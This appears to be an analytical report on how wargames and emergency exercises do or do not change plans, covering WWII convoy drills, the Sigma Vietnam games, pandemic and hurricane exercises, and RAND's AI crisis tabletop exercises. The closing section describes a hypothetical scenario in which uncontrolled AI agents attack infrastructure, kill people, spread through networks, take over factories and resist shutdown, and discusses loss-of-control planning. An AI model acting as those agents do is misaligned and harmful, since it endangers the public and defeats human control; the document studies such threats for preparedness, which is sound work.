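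The games changed tactical drills, which are several levels below a war plan. Frederic Walker, an anti-submarine specialist who commanded an escort group, had already devised a drill called Buttercup. In it, several escorts responded to a night U-boat attack by searching one side of the convoy by eye and by sonar to force the U-boat under water. WATU's first drill, Raspberry, extended the response to the convoy's whole perimeter, started the escorts further out, and had them turn inward and search by sonar first. WATU's head, Captain Gilbert Roberts, briefed his superior on it in early April 1942, and escorts apparently first used it with a convoy that May. The Navy later published it in the Atlantic Convoy Instructions.

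These details come from Carlson's *Western Approaches Tactical Unit* (2025), which compares Admiralty records with the usual account of the unit. That account relies heavily on memoirs that Roberts wrote more than 20 years after the war, and Carlson found errors in its dates, tactics and claims of credit. Roberts dismissed Buttercup, arguing that U-boats would fire from inside the convoy's lanes and then submerge. German documents and U-boat commanders' biographies contradict him, and the drill that the Navy published does not fit his reasoning either.

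The correction matters most for the unit's most famous success, a countermeasure known as Step Aside. In September 1943 Germany introduced a torpedo that homed in on propeller noise. Defence Online (2018), reporting on a recreation of WATU by the UK's defence laboratory, credits the Wrens with discovering and modelling the response. Roberts claimed that the unit had designed the countermeasure and sent it out in less than a day.

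Carlson concludes that WATU had nothing to do with the manoeuvre. Civilian engineers in another department developed it, and the commander of Western Approaches sent out a first draft on 27 September, eight days after the torpedo's first use against a convoy. The manoeuvre worked mainly because the escort slowed to seven or eight knots, which made its propeller too quiet for the torpedo to follow. It did not end the danger, since the torpedoes had hit nearly two dozen escorts by the end of the war.

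Historians still disagree about how much credit WATU deserves for the rest. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* describes its escort tactics as "highly effective" products of wargaming, whereas Carlson calls its work derivative and thinks its real achievement was training about 5,000 officers. But derivative work still counts as revision, because the unit altered an existing drill and the Navy put the altered version into its written instructions. One of Walker's biographers, Commander D. E. G. Wemyss, wrote in 1948 that the tactical school had worked out the drills and passed them on to escorts at sea.

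The Navy kept revising the drills and did not accept every one it received. It rejected Gooseberry, a response to daylight attacks, in favour of another drill. In May 1943 it cancelled Raspberry, and the replacement put the visual search first again, as Walker had done. The link between WATU and the drills is therefore strong, but it is weaker between particular game moves and particular changes to a drill, because so much of what people know about the games comes from Roberts.

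One of Roberts's best-known stories also raises doubts about how he used wargames. Admiral Sir Max Horton, a former submariner, is supposed to have played the U-boat against a young Wren, Janet Okell, and lost five times in a row to a search method the unit was promoting. A 1954 biography of Horton gives a different version, and Carlson believes that Roberts, who was adjudicating, skewed the results. If so, Roberts was using the game to win a powerful admiral's support for a tactic, much as the Russian staff had used the Kiev game to win its generals' support for a plan.

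### Results that policymakers set aside

In 1964 the Pentagon used wargames to test whether threatening and bombing North Vietnam would make its leaders call off the insurgency in the South, an idea associated with Walt Rostow, a State Department official. The first game, Sigma I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April with three teams of about 15 players, according to the archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. One team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third China. After each move, a control group of experts updated the situation.

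In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, the CIA officer Harold Ford describes the end of a Vietnam wargame. North Vietnam had been heavily bombed but was still increasing its military pressure on the South. The American team could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, head of the US Air Force, angrily claimed that the game had been rigged. Ford knew of no effect that the game had on planning.

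More senior players took part in Sigma II-64 that September, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy secretary of defense, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and LeMay. This game also ended in stalemate, and according to Ford's later history for the CIA, strategists continued to plan as if neither game had taken place. In the game, the officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and President Johnson actually sent them on 8 March.

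Sigma is famous for how closely its dates matched the real ones, but the match was partly luck, and officials would have been right to distrust a single forecast. They had better reasons to take the result about bombing seriously, because an interagency working group had reached much the same conclusion in March 1964 and a panel of intelligence officers did so that November. Neither group had more influence than the games, so distrust of wargaming does not fully explain why the games had so little.

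Timing partly explains why the Sigma games had little effect on war plans. At a White House meeting on 7 September 1964, senior officials agreed that air attacks were "inevitable" and would probably begin early in the new year. *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* had proposed holding the game in mid-September. In November, Johnson set up a group to work out how, rather than whether, to expand the war. Another Sigma game began on 26 July 1965, days after the meetings at which Johnson had more or less decided to commit large numbers of troops. Senior officials cut its final briefing from a few hours to 30 minutes.

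The 1964 games did influence one official who argued against escalation. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that Under Secretary of State George Ball asked Secretary Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Schneider and Ganz also say the games influenced the CIA's director, John McCone, who took part. That is less convincing, because a former assistant told the CIA historian that McCone hated wargames and attended only one session of Sigma II.

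Ball sent a long critique of the policy to Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy on 5 October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the memorandum records that officials did not formally discuss it until 7 November, when it became material for the group planning the expansion. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the games' results got past McNamara to the president. Bundy thought the conclusion "too harsh", according to an article by the historian H. R. McMaster quoted in the blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009).

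Some of the resistance had a reasonable basis. At the Hoover Institution panel, the historian Mark Moyar pointed out that Sigma mostly tested graduated pressure, in which the United States would increase the bombing step by step. The Joint Chiefs wanted a heavy blow at the start, so they could accept the result and still favour bombing. Moyar also thinks Johnson already expected a long and bloody war, but feared that leaving would cost the United States most of East Asia. If so, Johnson had little reason to change his mind because of a game that showed how badly the war would go.

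A more recent dispute concerns Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, for which US officers ran eight major tabletop wargames to test plans. The Washington Post later reported that Ukrainian officials considered the games a failure because "it doesn't work like that now", in a war of trenches and ever-present drones. According to Halstead, wargamers replied that Ukraine had not adopted the plan the games produced. The counteroffensive therefore did not test that plan. Ukraine may still have been right to reject it if the games misjudged the effects of drones. Settling the question would require comparing the two plans and examining why Ukraine departed from the first.

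### What separates the cases

| Case | State of the plan | Repetition | Players | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1905 | Not yet begun | One game | General Staff officers | None traced to play |
| Schlieffen, 1905 | Developed, still open | Three rounds | The chief and his senior staff | French side altered; effect on German plan unknown |
| Kiev, 1914 | Settled | One game | Senior commanders | None known |
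| US Navy, 1919–1933 | Under revision | Many years | Officers who later ran the fleet | Probable influence on Orange and aviation |
| WATU, from 1942 | Drills still developing | Continuous | Instructors and escort officers | Written convoy drills |
| Sigma, 1964 | Momentum towards bombing | Two games, in a longer series | Working-level officials, then senior ones | None known |

A game seems most likely to change a plan when a draft exists but leaders have not yet committed to it. In 1905 British officers had no draft plan to amend, so they took the scenario from the game instead. By the time of Kiev and Sigma II, people with power over the plans had staked their authority on them. War Plan Orange stayed open to revision for so long that planners could still use a lesson a year after missing it.

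Repeating a wargame produces better evidence but does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The Pentagon ran ten Sigma games between 1962 and 1967, and Schneider and Ganz found their warnings remarkably consistent across different scenarios and players. Repetition can also entrench the organizers' assumptions. Carlson describes WATU's staff as experts at the anti-submarine game, but not at anti-submarine warfare.

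Decision-makers who take part in a wargame can act on its results more directly, but they also bring their commitments to it. Schlieffen could change his plan without persuading anyone, but he could also leave the French move he most feared out of the game. Several of the most powerful officials in Washington played in Sigma II, and some of them attacked the result.

It was also much easier for the Royal Navy to act on its results than for Johnson to act on Sigma's. The Navy could adopt a new escort drill by issuing a few pages of instructions, and commanders could try the drill on their next convoy and report back. Johnson would have had to give up a policy the government had tied its credibility to, and the first game had left the American team to choose between a wider war and a retreat.

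## Why do governments often fail to act on what civil emergency exercises find?

Governments have repeatedly found serious gaps during exercises, recorded them, and left many unfixed when the real emergency came. Yet emergency planners seldom have to ask for anything as painful as the retreat that the Sigma games implied, and few people object to hiring bus drivers or stockpiling masks before a disaster.

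### The intended route

The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which FEMA runs, sets out how exercise findings should lead to better plans. Evaluators record what they observed, and officials discuss draft findings at an after-action meeting. FEMA's template for the final document, *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), includes an improvement plan that gives a responsible organisation, a contact person, a start date and a completion date for each corrective action. FEMA expects organisations to take those actions and use them in setting priorities for later exercises, which can test whether the remedy worked.

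Suppose evaluators find that a city has 300 buses for an evacuation but drivers for only 50. The improvement plan makes the transport department responsible for signing up 250 more drivers by 1 May, and in June the emergency managers call them out without warning. If only 90 turn up, the city still cannot evacuate even though the department has completed its action, and nobody would have known this without the retest.

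The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) provides a method for running and evaluating exercises, but no money or authority. Several US agencies that fund public health preparedness require after-action reports, but the field has no standard way of conducting after-action reviews, and fear of legal liability can discourage frank ones.

### Hurricane Pam, 2004

In September 1998 a hurricane heading for New Orleans turned away at the last moment. Louisiana officials began work on a plan for a direct hit and asked FEMA for funds in August 2000. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes the years of delay that followed, as budgets ran short and FEMA reassigned staff to homeland security. When money arrived in March 2004, the state had to spend it by the end of September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but these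 planners had only weeks to prepare, so they designed an exercise that would produce the plan.

More than 300 people from federal, state, parish and voluntary bodies met from 16 to 23 July 2004. In the scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation after the storm. To save money, the organisers had cut six topics, including evacuation before landfall, which FEMA witnesses said other studies had covered. By 6 August the contractor, Innovative Emergency Management, had turned the workshop notes into a 120-page draft.

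The work stalled again when FEMA postponed a September session because it could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. A workshop on transport did not take place until late July 2005, and participants judged transport planning less than 10 per cent done. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall, but New Orleans's emergency chief told them the city lacked qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August. Katrina struck two days later, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

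The House select committee that investigated Hurricane Katrina called the disaster "primarily a failure of initiative", whereas the 9/11 Commission had found a failure of imagination. Officials had already imagined such a flood in some detail in the Hurricane Pam exercise, which supports the committee's verdict.

### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

In October 2016, Britain's three-day Exercise Cygnus simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. It was built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The more than 950 participants came from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved nations, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and other local responders.

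The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead could not expand enough. Hospitals planned to move patients into social care, which would need a great deal of support to take them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that in February 2017 a subcommittee of ministers, chaired by Prime Minister Theresa May, agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways of controlling transmission. None of the three ideas appeared in the work plan of the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up to follow the exercise. The subcommittee never met again. The board missed its deadline of early 2018 and held no meetings for a year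 from November 2018.

By June 2020, after the first wave of COVID-19 had peaked, the government had completed eight of the 22 lessons. Its progress table, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, lists six more as partly addressed and the other eight as ongoing. The table marks lessons on hospital triage and surge capacity as complete because officials had written two internal briefing papers. But in November 2019 the NHS was still developing the guidance that hospitals would use, and the Inquiry counted surge planning as unfinished when the pandemic began.

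### Crimson Contagion, 2019

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier in the year. The participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments and coalition regions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private partners. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu had begun to spread between people. HuffPost reported that the simulated outbreak started in China and that officials in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

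HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that federal plans put HHS in charge of a pandemic response, but HHS could not order other departments to act and had no ready money to pay them. Presidential directives conflicted on who was in charge, and some participants were still unsure during the exercise. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country also lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough masks, syringes and drugs, and states did not know how to request what the federal government had.

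The final report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. In September 2019 the president ordered agencies to modernise influenza vaccine production, but HHS's report mentions the order without crediting the exercise for it.

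In five months the government had time to settle who was in charge but not to build factories, so it would be unfair to blame the shortage of masks on a failure to heed this exercise. Participants had also disagreed about whether the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, could apply to a pandemic, and HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely. President Trump issued one in March 2020, when the virus was already spreading.

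The report's recommendations were also weak. One was that HHS should "consider authorizing the development of a legislative proposal" on domestic manufacturing, which is still several steps away from producing masks. The recommendations usually name an organisation, but the table of contents lists no improvement plan.

### Causes of inaction

Sometimes governments fail to act because nobody has been assigned the work. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had contained MERS the year before and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to allocate the actions but did not. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the briefing and the comparison were never finished, though both would have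 been useful in early 2020. The buses in the Pam timeline had a similar problem, since participants had labelled them "Local/State/Federal" and each level of government could expect another to provide them.

Setting up a committee to act on an exercise's findings does not necessarily make anyone responsible for doing so. Two departments co-chaired the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, and it reported to a ministerial subcommittee that had stopped meeting. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he found the board's existence reassuring.

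Money was a different kind of obstacle in each case. A senior FEMA official could presumably have found $15,000 for travel if the work had been a priority, but only Congress could provide the $10 billion that HHS wanted. In Britain, Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil contingencies, warned in August 2017 that the health department had committed too few resources to the programme.

That warning matters because British witnesses often blamed a competing crisis. From 2018 the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Officials paused work on a single document explaining how the parts of a pandemic response would fit together, and Northern Ireland stopped updating its guidance on surges in health and social care. The Inquiry accepted that this caused delay but concluded the work would have been late anyway.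 The Cabinet Office had also reordered its priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009, so a follow-up plan that depends on several quiet years is unrealistic. Two former ministers argued that Yellowhammer also helped the pandemic response, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could then reassign.

The effect of staff turnover is harder to assess. Witnesses described a "revolving door" of ministers, and the Inquiry named the loss of institutional memory as a cause of inaction. But Hancock did learn about Cygnus despite the change of minister, although the delays to the follow-up apparently made less of an impression on him.

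Secrecy kept findings from people who could have used them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022, and its chief executive said that knowing about the quarantine question would have changed local planning. It obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. In May 2020, a health minister told Parliament that the department "does not routinely publish reports on exercises", according to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* (2020). HHS restricted its own report to people with a need to know and released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request. The Inquiry called secrecy only a possible cause of inaction, which seems right, because publishing findings puts pressure on governments to act but does not fund the changes.

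The choice of scenario also limited what the British government could learn from Cygnus. If it had acted on all 22 lessons, it would still have had no system of mass testing. In its risk assessments, it assumed that only influenza could cause a pandemic, and in 2019 it put the worst case for any other new infection at 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. Cygnus also began in the seventh week of its fictional pandemic, too late for players to try to contain the virus. No British exercise before 2020 tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Hammond told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many kinds of pandemic, but planning for three or four would have been much better than planning for one.

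Crimson Contagion also used influenza, but its main findings applied to COVID-19 because they concerned money and legal authority, which depend much less on the virus. Pam's scenario was almost exactly right, yet that did not ensure action.

The lack of a clear owner looks like the most basic of these problems, because somebody has to ask for the money and object when a manager pauses the work. One British exercise was followed by action on a task that was small and clearly belonged to someone. In March 2015, officials tested whether four NHS centres could treat several Ebola patients at once and found serious difficulties. Soon afterwards the NHS created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, and later commissioned four specialist centres for airborne ones, with eight beds in total. The Inquiry counted this as a notable success, although MERS and bird flu were also reasons for the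 programme.

### Did officials ever mean to act?

Some scholars doubt that preparedness documents are always meant to improve preparedness. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called certain emergency plans "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters that nobody knows how to control, such as a huge oil spill, and use them to persuade the public that experts can manage the danger. In a 2009 article, the political scientist Thomas Birkland applied the idea to "lessons learned" reports, which officials may issue to show that they have done something, long before anyone can tell whether an organisation has learned.

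Between 2008 and 2019, the British government repeatedly said in its national risk assessments that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS, the coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. It also concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves".

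But Clarke's theory explains published plans better than these exercises. A government that wanted to reassure the public would hardly have commissioned Cygnus, recorded that the country was not ready, and kept the report to itself. The reassurance seems to have worked mainly inside government, where Hancock took the existence of a board as a sign that the work was being done. That may be worse than reassuring the public, because Hancock had the power to act.

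The other reply to the sceptics is that the unfinished plans still helped. The Senate chapter reports that most Pam participants thought the draft plans were detailed enough to use. During Katrina, rescuers took people from the water to the nearest high ground, as the Pam workshops had proposed, and medical teams set up triage centres that planners had refined days earlier. According to the chapter, the rescue scheme was only half successful, and some of the praise for the plans comes from the head of the company that wrote them. The Senate's overall findings in *Hurricane Katrina* were that officials had used concepts from the drafts with some success, but that many of Pam's warnings went unheeded.

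After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. They also widened three dormant research contracts to cover other infectious diseases. These included one, activated by the government for COVID-19, to study how the public responded to official messages. Officials could finish this work at their desks, but the lessons left unfinished more often required beds, staff or agreement between organisations.

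Research has not yet established how typical these cases are. The scoping review *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) found evidence that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence and help organisations identify gaps in their plans, but much of that evidence came from participants' own reports. An earlier systematic review of hospital training for mass-casualty incidents (Hsu and colleagues, 2004) judged the evidence too weak for firm conclusions. Confidence after an exercise is easy to measure, but it reveals little about whether anyone later closed the gaps. The number of completed actions is a better measure, provided that someone other than the responsible department decides what counts as complete.

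### Pegasus and the War Books

The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging its design. It also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan stating who would do what. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, reported that the government broadly agreed with the Inquiry but avoided several of its main proposals, including an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, which the chair, Heather Hallett, had considered the most important. Oversight remains with ministers. The UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* describes boards for each catastrophic risk, which pass problems up to a resilience committee of the National Security Council.

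Exercise Pegasus was the first large test of the new approach. It took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 and involved thousands of people from every government department, the devolved governments and local bodies. The organisers had corrected some of the faults of Cygnus. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the three days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus, so players faced a disease other than influenza and began before it had spread widely. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that organisers also planned to use feedback in the design from 17 local resilience forums that had taken part in a preliminary tabletop exercise.

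The health department led Pegasus while drafting a new pandemic strategy, so it could use the findings in that strategy. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* says that it builds on early findings from the exercise. It replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which officials had still not updated when COVID-19 arrived, and HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment behind it at about £1 billion. On the scale of policy change, this counts as both a new text and new money. It is unclear how much of either is due to Pegasus, since the strategy also draws on the COVID-19 pandemic and the Inquiry.

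Publication has been slower. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would take place in the summer and that the full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is about a year after the main exercise, while the Inquiry had recommended three months. In the meantime, departments can act on interim findings, but outsiders cannot check whether they have.

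The government is also revising its War Books, the classified plans for running the country in a war or similar crisis, for the first time since 2004. LBC's *UK to hold biggest home defence exercise in decades* reports that a national exercise called Albiston Shadow will follow in 2027, alongside a wider NATO exercise. Ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to spend several days practising their response to "hybrid" attacks, which stop short of open war and could include sabotage and cyberattacks.

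Officials will use the exercise to revise the new War Books, rather than just rehearse them, only if they still treat the books as drafts in 2027. Outsiders may never find out whether the books were revised, because the Inquiry's rule on publishing reports and action plans has an exception for national security. Parliament could still ask the Cabinet Office how many corrective actions it had assigned, and how many were overdue, without seeing the plans.

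## How is a tabletop exercise on an AI incident built?

Exercise Cygnus could show that Britain was unready for a pandemic partly because Britain had written plans to compare with the scenario. Designers of exercises on AI incidents often have no such plans. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has run a long series of exercises that start from the crisis instead. Officials and experts face an emergency caused by AI, and the organisers record what the players wish the government had prepared.

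RAND's Infinite Potential series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND developed the format in the early 1990s for exercises about nuclear weapons.

### The Day After method

The US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War should affect American strategy. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe the exercises that RAND ran to find out. There were four scenarios, among them a loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal and a nuclear conflict in South Asia, and 239 officials, congressional staff, analysts and journalists took part in at least one. Participants met in groups of six to 12 as advisers to the president, and each group wrote the president a memo at each of three steps:

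1. *The Day Of.* The nuclear status quo changes in some critical way.
2. *The Day After.* Somebody has used a nuclear weapon.
3. *The Day Before.* The clock goes back months or years, and the group considers which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less harmful.

The team had considered other ways of finding out what people in Washington thought. A review of published work would have covered only the few people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. Two-sided gaming, with some participants playing the new nuclear power, would have tested the other participants' ideas harder. But each game might have gone differently, making the groups' strategies hard to compare, and running the games would have left staff less time to watch the players.

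RAND's AI exercises still make this trade. Every group faces the same problem, but no opponent can exploit a bad decision.

Millot and colleagues did not claim that their findings were statistically relevant, but they thought they had identified the schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington. This is a reasonable use of such groups, because a few discussions can show that an option has serious supporters, even though they can't show how many it has.

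In 1995 RAND used the method to study cyberattacks for the Defense Department. It ran the exercise six times over about five months, revising it each time, with more than 170 participants (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, *Strategic Information Warfare*, 1996). In the scenario, Iran and its allies attacked computer systems in Saudi Arabia and the United States during a crisis in the Persian Gulf. The groups met difficulties that recur in the AI exercises thirty years later. They might not know who was attacking, or whether a failure was an attack, and they wanted the president's office to provide one clear leader for the response.

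### A cabinet meeting in two hours

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which takes two hours and requires no preparation from its 10 to 16 players, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. In the reported runs, the players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the US president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

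The scenario takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing mentions a change, players assume that politics, technology and the weak points in computer networks are much as they are today. RAND chose the short interval because AI is improving quickly. The interval also helps players avoid arguing about what the world will look like in 20 years.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss their aims, the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and the likely consequences, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or moves in an unexpected direction, and the expert briefs them again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first response in hindsight.

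Some runs also include backcasting, in which players work backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it or soften its effects. This is the old "Day Before" step, now optional, on which every group wrote a memo in the 1990s.

Nobody adjudicates the outcome of the players' decisions. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second begins in much the same way whatever the group recommended in the first. Players can regret a decision when they hear the second briefing, but they do not find out whether it would have worked.

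### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a mix of current and former officials and policy analysts. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, even closer to the date of the exercise than is usual.

The first turn begins after a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but the government does not know who is responsible.

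In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, the players would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, the players might want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

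The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Suppose a group had advised the president to mobilise against China. The group now needs Beijing's help while American forces are in position to fight China. The president can order the ships home, but the agents have already had a week to spread, and Chinese leaders may doubt the American explanation. The group could not have avoided this problem by choosing both options, because players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise quickly against China while seeking close cooperation with it. With only one turn, the group could have recommended both a firm response and consultation with Beijing without having to notice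 the conflict.

The first turn also pushes players towards drastic action, because they know least about the attacker at that point. Players said they would favour more aggressive responses if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

However, the culprit is always an AI agent, so the second turn reveals only one of the possible mistakes. A group that mobilised against China learns that it was wrong, while a group that shared information with China seems to have been wise, though the same choice could have been disastrous if China had been the attacker. RAND could test the players' judgement more fairly by varying the culprit between runs. Players who know the exercise is about AGI may also suspect AI from the start, which officials in a real crisis would have less reason to do.

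Players regarded some actions as "no-regret" responses because they seemed sound whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term is a little generous, because isolating a data centre could still cut off a hospital, and players admitted that they did not know what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society.

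All four groups also wanted to shut down vulnerable systems before the attack reached them, although they doubted that the government could do it. In 1995, participants broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence. The later groups had a better reason to try, because disconnecting a system might protect it from an attacker that spread by itself. Neither exercise shows whether a shutdown would work, since all the systems were imaginary.

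### How notes become playbooks

A dedicated notetaker records the questions central to the discussion, along with the capabilities and playbooks that players want. The notetaker also looks for needs that the discussion implies but nobody states. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then compare the notes from several runs and decide which judgements mattered most. The lists in the after-action report are therefore partly the analysts' interpretation. For Robot Insurgency, they listed seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

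The shutdown problem appears on all three lists. Players asked which systems they could switch off without switching off everything, and analysts recorded this as a key issue. The matching capability is a way to shut down selected systems in cooperation with the companies that make and operate them. The playbook would explain how to carry out the shutdown without catastrophic effects on the population. Other questions led to entries on the lists in a similar way:

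| Question | Capability wanted | Playbook wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Who did this, and was China involved? | Rapid analysis of AI models and their origin; a back channel to China | Rapid international cooperation |
| What can we shut down, short of everything? | Targeted shutdown, arranged with companies | Shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure |
| How will the public respond? | None listed | Public messaging |
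| What does the AI want, and can we communicate with it? | Means to counterattack | Rules of engagement for novel threats |

Players could list a measure without agreeing on its contents. Two groups wanted a plan for communicating with the public but could not decide what it should tell people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Options for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

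The number of groups that raised a point is also a poor guide to its importance. In the second turn, all four groups recommended responses that required close coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group said that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network. If that group was right, the other three had no reliable way to carry out their plans.

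Backcasting brought out objections that were easier to overlook during the crisis. In two runs, players considered what it would take to build shutdown switches into many kinds of networked products. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and questioned whether the government could work with so many companies. A switch is attractive while robots are killing people, but it has to be installed in peacetime, when a hacker or an overbearing government might also use it. RAND would probably get better recommendations if it made backcasting compulsory again.

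The exercise produces a list of needs and does not test an existing policy. RAND initiated the four runs itself, and players had no real government plan to test. They did use one official document, the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, to decide what to protect, but found that they needed more detail about which infrastructure was most at risk and how to disconnect it. That is a useful criticism of the list for this purpose, but it arose by chance. Organisers who wanted to revise the list would have invited the officials who maintain it and asked players to use it under time pressure.

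Girven, a RAND researcher on the series, describes Infinite Potential as "a way to rehearse crisis response before the crisis arrives". A rehearsal, as the term is used here, needs a plan, and the players said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. The exercise therefore comes before both rehearsal and revision. Hurricane Pam also began without a finished plan, but it left officials with a detailed draft. The list from Infinite Potential, which includes "public messaging strategies", is much further from something an official could use.

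Smith and colleagues propose two ways to extend the exercise. RAND could repeat the scenario after giving players one of the capabilities they had asked for, such as rapid attribution, and see whether it helped. It could also write playbooks in advance and ask players to criticise them. The second proposal is closer to a revision exercise because players would have a text to find fault with. An agency would still have to be willing to adopt the corrected version for actual policy to change.

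### What the other games found

By autumn 2025, Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. On its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, RAND now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

The after-action reports all share the main title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover the Two Moonshots scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company then announces that it has already done so. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) analyse a scenario in which a virus made with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. RAND's report on Societal Warfare describes a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

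RAND has also begun to combine results from several scenarios. A 2026 synthesis on loss of control draws on games in five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control but not Robot Insurgency. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts, also from 2026, combines games from two scenarios.

| Subject | Games | Dates | Prominent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 | Advice depended on whether players believed technical claims about AI |
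| Robot Insurgency | 4 | From spring 2025 | Advice depended on who had attacked |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 | Players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025–April 2026 | Attribution was slow, and federal and state governments coordinated poorly |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025–February 2026 | Lists of preparations for a collapse of legitimacy, economic stability or technical control |
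| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025–May 2026 | Job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets |

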